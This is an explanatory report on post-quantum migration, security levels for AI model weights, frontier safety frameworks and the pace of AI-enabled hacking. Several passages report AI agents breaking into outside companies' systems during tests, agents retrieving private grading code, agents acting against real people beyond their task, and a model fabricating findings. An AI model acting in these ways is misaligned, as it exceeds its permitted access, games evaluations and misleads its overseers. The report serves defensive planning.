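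Within days, Google and Mozilla brought their own migrations forward and the price of bitcoin dropped sharply, according to a Reuters report carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Bitcoin's signatures depend on a 256-bit elliptic curve. Tsai quotes a CoinDesk report that four wallets, untouched since the network's first year, each moved 50 bitcoins to a safer type of address hours after the government's warning.

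Soghoian worries that a panicked migration could take important systems down. Repairing the year 2000 computer bug also meant racing to change old systems everywhere, but that work included years of planning and testing. For most organisations, an outage next month from a rushed change is more likely than an attack by someone who can exploit a secret mathematical weakness.

### Z has more than one cause

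Mosca's inequality already allowed for an event like this, since Z also covers "any other relevant advance", but planners focused mostly on quantum computers. Mosca and Piani's annual survey covers only that threat, so its forecasts give a minimum for the total risk that the cryptography will be broken.

Even a small second risk shortens the deadline considerably. The illustrative forecast used earlier for Mosca's inequality put the chance of a quantum attack at 10% within 5 years and 30% within 10. If there is also an independent 2% chance each year that someone finds a practical attack by mathematics alone, the combined risk is about 19% within 5 years and 43% within 10. A planner who accepts a 10% risk would have five years to replace signatures under the original forecast, but only about two and a half with the second risk included, assuming the quantum risk is spread evenly over those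 five years.

The 2% is invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate it. For decades planners could reasonably set it close to zero, because mathematicians had tried for 40 years to break RSA and elliptic curves and had found no practical way to do it on ordinary computers. That record is less reassuring now because, according to the joint government statement, the latest AI models have solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics. Models this capable have been available to try against these methods for a few months at most.

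Advances in quantum computing also give more warning than advances in mathematics, because outsiders can follow them through published figures such as the number of working logical qubits. Mathematical research has no comparable measure. An attack that ran on ordinary computers would also need no new machine, so it could be used very soon after its discovery. In this case the companies and the government knew before the public did, and organisations waiting for evidence got a press release without any details.

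A mathematical weakness can also become exploitable gradually. An attack may at first cost too much for anyone to run, then become affordable to a few governments, and later to criminals. Valsorda thinks the words "immediate and widespread" may describe the early stage, when an attack exists but few can afford it. Z is then a different date for each class of attacker, so the planner has to decide which attackers the data needs protection from.

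### Work done for another reason

The migration to post-quantum cryptography was a response to quantum computers, but it also removes the methods in which AI found weaknesses. On December 2, an organisation that had already switched its key exchange to ML-KEM had little left to do to keep its communications secret. Most browser traffic to Cloudflare's network already used ML-KEM. Most of those connections also use Curve25519, but a weakness in the curve alone doesn't expose them.

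An organisation that had put off post-quantum migration because it doubted the quantum forecasts was worse off, even if it was right that no code-breaking quantum computer would exist by 2035. It still had to replace everything at short notice, while competing for engineers and suppliers with everyone else who had waited.

Digital signatures were the weak point in nearly everyone's post-quantum migration. Valsorda wrote that post-quantum authentication had gone "from a later thing to a now thing". But products that supported it still lagged, so the NSA listed stopgaps.

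Switching to ML-KEM helped partly by luck, since it would have done nothing if AI had found the weakness in AES or in the hash functions used for signing. Other parts of a migration programme would have been useful wherever the weakness was. An inventory shows where any affected method is used, and a device that can accept new cryptography by software update can take any replacement that fits its memory. A planner who can't predict the next weakness has reason to do those parts early.

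### Insurance against a flaw in the replacement

HAWK and the lattice papers show that the algorithms people migrate to may also turn out to be weak. Had HAWK become a standard and gone into millions of devices before anyone found the attack, the devices' owners would have had to migrate again. ML-KEM is already in browsers, web servers and messaging apps such as Signal and iMessage. The new algorithm doesn't threaten ML-KEM today, but a much better one might.

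Crypto-agility would make a second migration shorter, because an organisation would only have to test and install the new method. However, it requires engineering work in advance that may never prove necessary. A system that can use several methods may also let an attacker make it use the weakest one.

Agility also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. If ML-KEM failed in 2035, an organisation could replace it within weeks, but years of stored traffic would still become readable. Only a second layer of encryption, applied when the messages were sent, would have protected them. Hybrids supply that layer, but the ones in common use offer less protection after the December news because their second method is an elliptic curve.

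Gupta and Rana used invented odds to give a hybrid of an elliptic curve and ML-KEM a 0.15% chance of failure. If Valsorda's reading implies a 50% chance of a practical break of the curve, and the odds for ML-KEM stay the same, the hybrid's chance of failure rises to 1.5%. This calculation still assumes that the two breaks are independent, which is harder to defend now that AI models have found weaknesses in both kinds of cryptography within a few months.

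To address this problem, CIRG encourages hybrids that combine methods with different mathematical foundations. It also wants NIST to prioritise standardising a wider range of public-key methods, even at some loss of efficiency. The need is greatest for key exchange, because NIST's 2024 standards include a fallback for signatures, SLH-DSA, but none for key exchange. CIRG also asks AI developers to report which systems they attacked without success and how much effort they spent, which would give planners some basis for judging how well each method has resisted AI attacks.

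### Who may look for weaknesses

The findings started an argument about whether AI companies should do this research. Reuters reported on December 6 that the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry, limit what commercial users can do with AI models in this area, and let the agency see significant findings first. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. Anthropic reportedly paused in October and Google in November. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, or who would enforce them.

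There is a serious case for some control. Cryptography protects nearly everything and takes years to replace, so publishing an attack early would let criminals use it long before most of their targets could respond. Software companies often have about three months to fix a bug before its finder publishes it, but that would be too short here. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees what, and when. The companies accept part of this argument and have restricted access to their findings. They are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

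They object to slowing the research itself. In their joint statement, they argue that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them" and that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and Chinese developers are working on the same problems, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead.

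The NSA is also an awkward gatekeeper because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. If it saw every discovery first, it could in principle keep some for its own use. Soghoian notes that the government has a process for deciding whether to disclose the flaws it finds, but thinks this process favours secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. Nobody without access to classified information can tell whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses. Requiring clearances might also cut some foreign cryptographers off from their own work. In the 1990s the American government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption, and eventually failed.

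Limits on what customers can do with a model seem easier to justify than limits on research. They make attacks harder for people who could not train such a model themselves, and they hinder defenders relatively little. If research were halted, capable foreign states could continue theirs, while the companies best placed to find the next weakness would stop looking. Planners would also estimate Z less accurately, because they would no longer learn how well the remaining methods resist better models.

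Even where it is justified, secrecy about the discoveries already made makes it harder to decide which systems to replace first. A hospital with money to replace half its vulnerable systems this year would like to know whether to start with those that use P-256 or RSA. As Soghoian understands it, the people who could answer are sworn to secrecy, so the hospital has to guess from a footnote or replace systems in whatever order its suppliers allow.

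## Security levels for model weights and how long they take to reach

An organisation can replace a weak elliptic curve with ML-KEM, but an AI developer has no such standard for protecting its model weights. The nearest thing to a migration target is the scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop, so a developer first has to decide which attackers it is worried about.

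### What each level should stop

RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and collected 38 ways of stealing weights. These include cracking passwords, bribing staff, planting a job candidate and breaking in with weapons. The researchers then judged which kinds of attacker could use each method and chose security measures to match.

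| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login; a log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops; physical security keys for sensitive logins; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard; several people must approve sensitive actions; decoys expose intruders |
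| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits how fast data can leave; chips protect the weights even while using them; the company vets its investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The weights sit on a completely isolated network; nobody enters unsupervised; hardware comes from in-house or from an extremely reliable supplier |

Each level includes the measures of all the levels below it. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because state attackers can probably get through some layers in ways the defender doesn't know about.

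Moving from SL3 to SL4 requires a different kind of work because the attackers now include states. Eight of the 38 attack methods are infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, and RAND no longer trusts software alone for the most critical protections against them. One hardware protection is a physical limit on outgoing data. If a connection carries only one megabyte a second, stealing a two-terabyte model through it would take about 23 days, even if the thief controlled all the software. At four bytes per token, the same connection carries 250,000 tokens of text a second, which is plenty for a research team but perhaps not for a popular public service. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

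SL4 should stop the kind of operation that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 times a year. SL5 is for the handful of targets that such a state wants most. A developer doesn't know where it ranks on a foreign government's list of targets, so it can't be sure which of the two levels it needs.

The numbered levels are also inexact. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers its level is defined against, while SL5 requires only that someone could "plausibly" claim the system stops most of them. RAND rates each attack method on a single attempt, but determined attackers make several. If attempts are independent, a defence that stops 95% of them has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts.

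The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A developer aiming for SL5 has to plan for a target that may prove too low or needlessly high.

### Estimates of the migration time

In a 2024 report, RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. In the main chapters, RAND says only that some of the work may take years. The executive director of the non-profit Palisade Research, who had earlier worked on security at Anthropic, gave a more specific figure in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. The director attributed to RAND an estimate that some of the research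 and development could take as long as five years, but had no firm view on whether the figure was right and hoped it was too high.

Nevo, who led the RAND work, later gave a shorter estimate. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo wrote that the United States was still "years away" from being able to defend AI systems against hostile states, and proposed a national programme lasting two to three years.

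A non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025. In *Security* (2025), a talk that May, one of its leaders said the goal was to make it possible for American developers to deploy SL5 within three years. The group released its first draft standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets a target of 2028 or 2029, by which time a developer should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

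| Estimate | What would take that long | Length | Implied finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, as cited in the 2024 talk | Some of the research and development for SL5 | Up to 5 years | Up to 2029 |
| Nevo | A national programme to make SL5 available | 2 to 3 years | 2027 to 2028 |
| *Security* | Making SL5 an option for developers | Up to 3 years | 2028 |
| Thiergart and colleagues | The same, plus switching to it | Until 2028 or 2029, plus up to 6 months | 2028 to mid-2030 |

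The four dates are close together, but they are not independent forecasts. The task force took its definition of SL5 from RAND, and the Palisade speaker had discussed the subject with RAND's authors. Three of the four are also targets set by people who want the work done by then, and such targets tend to slip.

All four concern SL5. For SL4, a planner can look at how quickly developers have moved up the levels so far. In early 2024 the Palisade speaker guessed that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 the task force's co-leader thought most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an assessment from 2026, puts the leading companies broadly at SL3, and the *Financial Times* report that Faisal relayed in December placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. By these accounts, the leading companies have moved up one level at most in almost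 three years, and SL4 is harder to reach than SL3.

That pace is a rough guide, because different people made these judgements informally and RAND calls assessing real systems against the levels challenging and even controversial. A company can also appear to meet SL3 before its protections work. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but SL3 is supposed to cover a company's suppliers as well as its staff.

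### The slow parts

Thiergart and colleagues focused on measures that have to be started years in advance. They assume an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, though being listed doesn't imply endorsement.

In their design, a developer trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights sit in enclaves within that network, each in a single building. Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave, and a physical limit on outgoing data should keep the weights in even if every other defence fails. Researchers, and AI models that run experiments, work outside the enclaves on the wider isolated network.

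Any transfer too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted disks. This could rule out training one model across several sites, since the sites would constantly have to exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could, for example, synchronise once a day by carrying disks between them. They leave open whether an encrypted long-distance link could ever be safe enough against a state.

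Chip makers also take years to develop new security features. Ideally the AI chip would decrypt the weights, use them and encrypt everything again before it leaves the chip, so that an attacker who controls the rest of the computer learns nothing. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the computer's main processor for this protection, and commercial designs do not try to resist someone who can physically attack the hardware. An AI developer that wants stronger protection therefore has to ask for it while the chip is still being designed, because it can't buy influence over the design later.

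The building must meet much of the standard for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle secrets, with shielding against radio leaks, interlocking doors and normally no windows. According to Nevo, no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against attack by a top state. Nevo expects full-scale facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars and thinks the government should own them. The first step would be small pilot sites that run models but don't train them.

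Staff vetting is slow for both legal and practical reasons. The draft standard divides staff into five tiers. Only people in the top tier may enter the most secure rooms without an escort, and they must do so in pairs. A company can interview an applicant's references, but it can't do everything a government clearance involves. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5 or whether companies will need new legal authority.

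Some of the work cannot be scheduled because it depends on research. Outside data may contain material designed to manipulate the models that process it, and no known method reliably detects such material made by a sophisticated attacker. The draft still requires developers to screen the data and to fund research into better methods. RAND also wants a new kind of device for AI models, similar to the tamper-resistant modules that use a cryptographic key without releasing it.

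RAND normally advises developers to finish one level before starting the next, but says a developer that needs to climb several levels within a few years should begin the slow parts immediately. For example, if new chips take four years, a building three and a vetting system two, the project takes four years when all three start together, rather than nine when each waits for the one before.

Cost may slow progress toward the higher security levels more than engineering does. The Palisade speaker guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, which would put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors did not pay for it too. The speaker thought ordinary commercial incentives might get companies to SL3, and a few to SL4, but not to SL5.

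Anthropic has tried part of this and published the results. In April 2026 its public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, included a project to test its work under extreme security, with the first phase due on May 15. In early May Anthropic moved that deadline to September 30 so that the same people could work on more ordinary improvements, and wrote that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had a prototype and a list of the necessary controls, and had started using some of them, but it had mostly left physical security for later. Anthropic's assessment is a more direct estimate of Y than any in the table, and it suggests that even a well-funded developer would need until at least mid-2027, and perhaps well beyond 2028, to isolate its work.

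### Security that depends on what a model can do

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tie much of their security to their models' abilities. Each developer tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and strengthens a model's protection when it crosses a threshold. This makes sense because stealing a weak model does little harm, and strong security slows research.

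Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. One of Anthropic's thresholds is for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Its most powerful models have reached that threshold, so it keeps them under a set of protections called ASL-3, a level on a different scale from RAND's. The attackers that ASL-3 security has to cover, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), include criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, but state programmes only if they do not tailor their attacks to a target.

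In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers by excluding all sophisticated insiders, not just highly sophisticated ones working for a state. It argued that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, that someone who tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards was more likely to cause this than a thief, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. The comparison between tricks and theft is reasonable, but the small number of employees is less reassuring, because one person could give everybody the weights by publishing them.

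Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic's own plan for such models sets no RAND level and consists of security research projects, closer monitoring, tests of its safeguards and published risk reports.

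Anthropic argues that a careful developer who stops alone leaves the field to careless ones. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all its competitors have contained the risk better than it has.

GovAI concluded that being honest about constraints is better than retaining a commitment the company won't follow, though it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse. A critical essay, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic now both writes the argument for its own safety and judges whether that argument is good. Outside the two situations above, Anthropic is no longer obliged to have SL4 in place when a model crosses the threshold, though the old promise may well have been impossible to keep.

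It is also hard to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. Under the July text, the threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Anthropic revised this definition in both April and July 2026 and admits that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the version then in use, but noted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence.

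Google DeepMind has moved towards stronger protection since 2025, when Nevo complained that it planned only SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) sets critical levels at which a model could do severe harm without additional safeguards. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 update raised the requirement for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. The update also added lower capability levels that prompt a review before a model becomes critical. Google DeepMind (2025) writes that it applies some security measures during normal development, before a model reaches any threshold.

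OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development. Protection against theft needs to be in place before release, because a thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, argues that unreleased models are the more valuable target because they are the most advanced.

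OpenAI has acted ahead of a threshold at least once. It says it added security controls in June 2025, as its models approached High capability in biology. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August, after an unreleased model had got into outside systems during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI tightened its internal controls, paused its largest planned training run of one kind and began preparing a new version of the framework. A developer whose protection isn't ready when a model reaches a threshold can either pause, as OpenAI did, or carry on without it.

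### The White House dates

The American government has set dates instead. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These dates carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes as a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on September 29.

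Both dates fall within about four months of the signing, so they can cover only what a company can do quickly. The requirements resemble the reporting duties that began the federal post-quantum programme. Companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the auditors may have little to check at first. Companies do not have to reach a particular RAND level by either date.

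The Accord could still make later deadlines possible. The public now has to guess a company's security level from conference talks and unnamed sources, but an auditor with access to the company's systems could measure it. A later RAND report sets out four ways to hold developers to a security standard: the government could enforce it on high-risk developers, the government could authorise developers who want to sell to federal agencies, an industry body could certify companies, or companies could regulate themselves with more government help. The Accord is closest to self-regulation.

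### How early a trigger has to fire

A thief can steal a dangerous model on the day its training ends, so the protection has to be finished by then. If the protection takes Y years to build, the work has to start at least Y years before training ends. If a developer starts only when the dangerous ability appears, the protection will be Y years late.

Developers can correct for this by setting the trigger lower. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer", meaning roughly that a model that passed the tests should still be safe if the developer increased its effective compute six times. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Anthropic's current policy includes an example in which it grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months, which is enough time to restrict who can open the weights but not to build an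 isolated network.

The necessary buffer grows quickly with the length of the project, from 81-fold for two years to 729-fold for three. No test can reliably show that a model is 729 times short of danger. Anthropic dropped its requirement for a sixfold buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to support even that. A trigger set three years ahead is in effect a forecast, and setting a date would work just as well.

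The buffer also runs out sooner when AI progress speeds up, which is when it matters most. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which in its example means 81-fold growth in a year instead of ninefold. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would last only about five months.

Dates work better than test thresholds for the slow parts of reaching a security level, because a builder or chip maker can plan around a date but can do little with a promise that depends on a future test result. Outsiders can also see when a company misses a date, but few of them can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

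A date may be wrong, as the federal 2035 deadline seems to have been. If it is too late, the developer trains a dangerous model before the protection exists. If it is too early, the developer puts up a very expensive building and slows its research to protect models that few states would bother to steal. A capability trigger avoids that waste and can require protection sooner if a model turns out much more capable than expected. Companies can change either kind of commitment, as Anthropic did with both its May deadline and its definition of automated research. The federal post-quantum dates are harder to change because the agencies that must meet them did not set them.

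The SL5 Task Force combines the two designs. Developers would prepare the buildings, chips and vetting by 2028 or 2029, and decide later whether to switch to SL5, based on what their models can do. This reduces the delay after a trigger from years to six months, much as crypto-agility shortens a second migration. Six months is short enough for a ten-month buffer but a month too long for a five-month one, so a developer whose AI had begun to speed up its own research would have to start the switch before the tests required it.

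The preparation may also come too late. Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to complete most of its main list of security improvements by July 1, 2027, and SL5 is not expected to be an option until 2028 or 2029. If models reach that capability in early 2027, they would arrive some months before the improvements are due and one to three years before SL5 is available.

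As a partial remedy, Nevo suggests using the small pilot sites as emergency storage for a model that its developer finds to be dangerous only after training it. The developer could keep using the model there, under much better protection than its own data centres offer, but could not train a successor there. This would work only if the pilot site already existed and the developer moved the weights before anyone stole them.

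## How fast AI is raising attackers' capability

RAND's security levels sort attackers by their capabilities, which AI is changing. A company at SL3 should keep out a criminal gang. If the gang can download a model that hacks as well as a state's professionals, the company may need SL4 to keep it out. For model weights, Z is therefore the time until a modest attacker with AI performs like a much stronger one without it. Tests of AI models and real intrusions give some idea of when that will be.

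### Measuring skill by the length of a task

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. When AI agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

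The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks by November 2026. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that AI models have about as much trouble with 2-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones,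 so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 took much less progress than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend therefore exaggerates the progress of older models, but the leading models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

A larger doubt is how well the tasks represent real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projected horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use in their own work. At 80% reliability, horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Breaking into a network is also messy, but the attacker gets clear feedback because a login either works or fails. Hacking may therefore resemble METR's tasks more than most research does.

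A horizon also hides a lot of variation between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A criminal who will rob anyone can look for victims whose defences the model always beats, but a thief who wants one company's weights has to get past whatever that company has built.

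### Attacks on simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, applies the same idea to hacking skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a stricter standard of 80% success and limits how much text a model can process on each task, which makes the horizons shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's, for example, was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't say by how much, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

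Cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, are a harder test because the model has to plan a whole attack and recover from its own mistakes. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, and a later version succeeded in six of ten attempts.

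The Last Ones was weakly defended and contained an attack route that AISI had planted. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the next big test, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI spent five months building it and expected it to stay difficult for some time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

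The price of an attack may matter as much as the skill behind it. At the median cost, $10,000 pays for about 60 such intrusions. A defence that would probably stop one attempt by a gang may not stop dozens.

The conditions favoured the models, because AISI had switched off their safeguards and nobody was watching the network for intruders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if they already had a foothold. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes a test might also have passed a harder one. That is true for networks like this one, but the models could do worse against a network with a security team on duty.

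Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, gives some idea of how much a security team might matter, because the new model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in but hardly any better at staying unnoticed. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks, up from 94% for the older model, and every time at finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%. It scored 52% at evading detection, compared with 51% for the older model, and had no success against fully hardened targets.

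### Intrusions outside the tests

Attackers have used AI in real operations since at least 2025. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described how a group it judged to be backed by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check them. These attackers were already strong, and AI mainly saved them labour.

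The evidence about weaker attackers is more recent. Britain's NCSC said in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined software made for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. According to the NCSC, they exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. AI had made their attacks faster and cheaper, but they remained well short of a state's capability.

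Between July and September 2026, models also got into outside companies' systems during tests, which their developers had not intended. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, lists models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that did this, and reports that most used basic methods, such as reusing exposed credentials. The largest case was the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra was not involved, so breaking into a real company didn't require the models that later solved Zero Energy.

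A smaller episode that month is more relevant to model weights, because AI agents reached something on a developer's own systems that the developer had meant to keep from them. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that five agents had run commands on its research computers and retrieved private grading code. The agents were already working for OpenAI, which gave them an advantage an outside attacker would lack.

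Such accidents also make Z harder to measure. In August, AISI disclosed that agents it was testing had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. It then paused its riskiest cyber tests, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its work. Keeping agents off the internet is safer but makes the tests less like real attacks.

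### How long a head start lasts

Developers try to give defenders time by restricting access to the models that are best at hacking. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a limited group in April 2026 so that its members could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with safeguards that limit help with hacking, and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users.

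The head start ends when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, because anyone can then download it and remove its safeguards. AISI measured the lag by finding older closed models that performed about as well as new open-weight ones. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short hacking tasks. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

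If the newer lag still holds, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview was due between August and November 2026. One as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, would follow between mid-March and mid-June 2027, or by mid-September at the longest lag measured in 2025. These dates could be too early, because AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. But AISI also thinks its tests slightly understated what open-weight models can do, which would make the true lag a little shorter.

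Cost won't delay attackers much once the weights are out. AISI spent about $85 per long attempt on a simulated network with either Claude model, and estimated that an attempt would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. DeepSeek V4-Pro was less capable on the networks, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

Some attackers won't have to wait for an open-weight model, because they can buy access from an illegal reseller or try to trick the public version of a restricted model into helping. OpenAI reports that in tests of such tricks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about even odds of getting at least one request through in eight tries against Astra. OpenAI also monitors accounts and sets stricter limits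 on those it considers high-risk, so it might catch a persistent attacker before any attempt succeeds.

Attackers who stole the weights of a strong hacking model would no longer have to wait for that capability, so one theft could shorten Z for every other developer.

A head start of four to seven months is enough time to fix many software flaws, but far too little to design a new chip or put up a building.

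### What a theft needs besides hacking

A thief who gets into the network still has to get a very large file out, which would take about 23 days under the hardware limit in the earlier example. During that time the thief must avoid detection, the skill that barely improved in Irregular's tests. If a theft required five separate evasions, each with a 52% chance of success, the whole attempt would succeed about 4% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why an attacker who always manages to break in could still fail to steal the weights.

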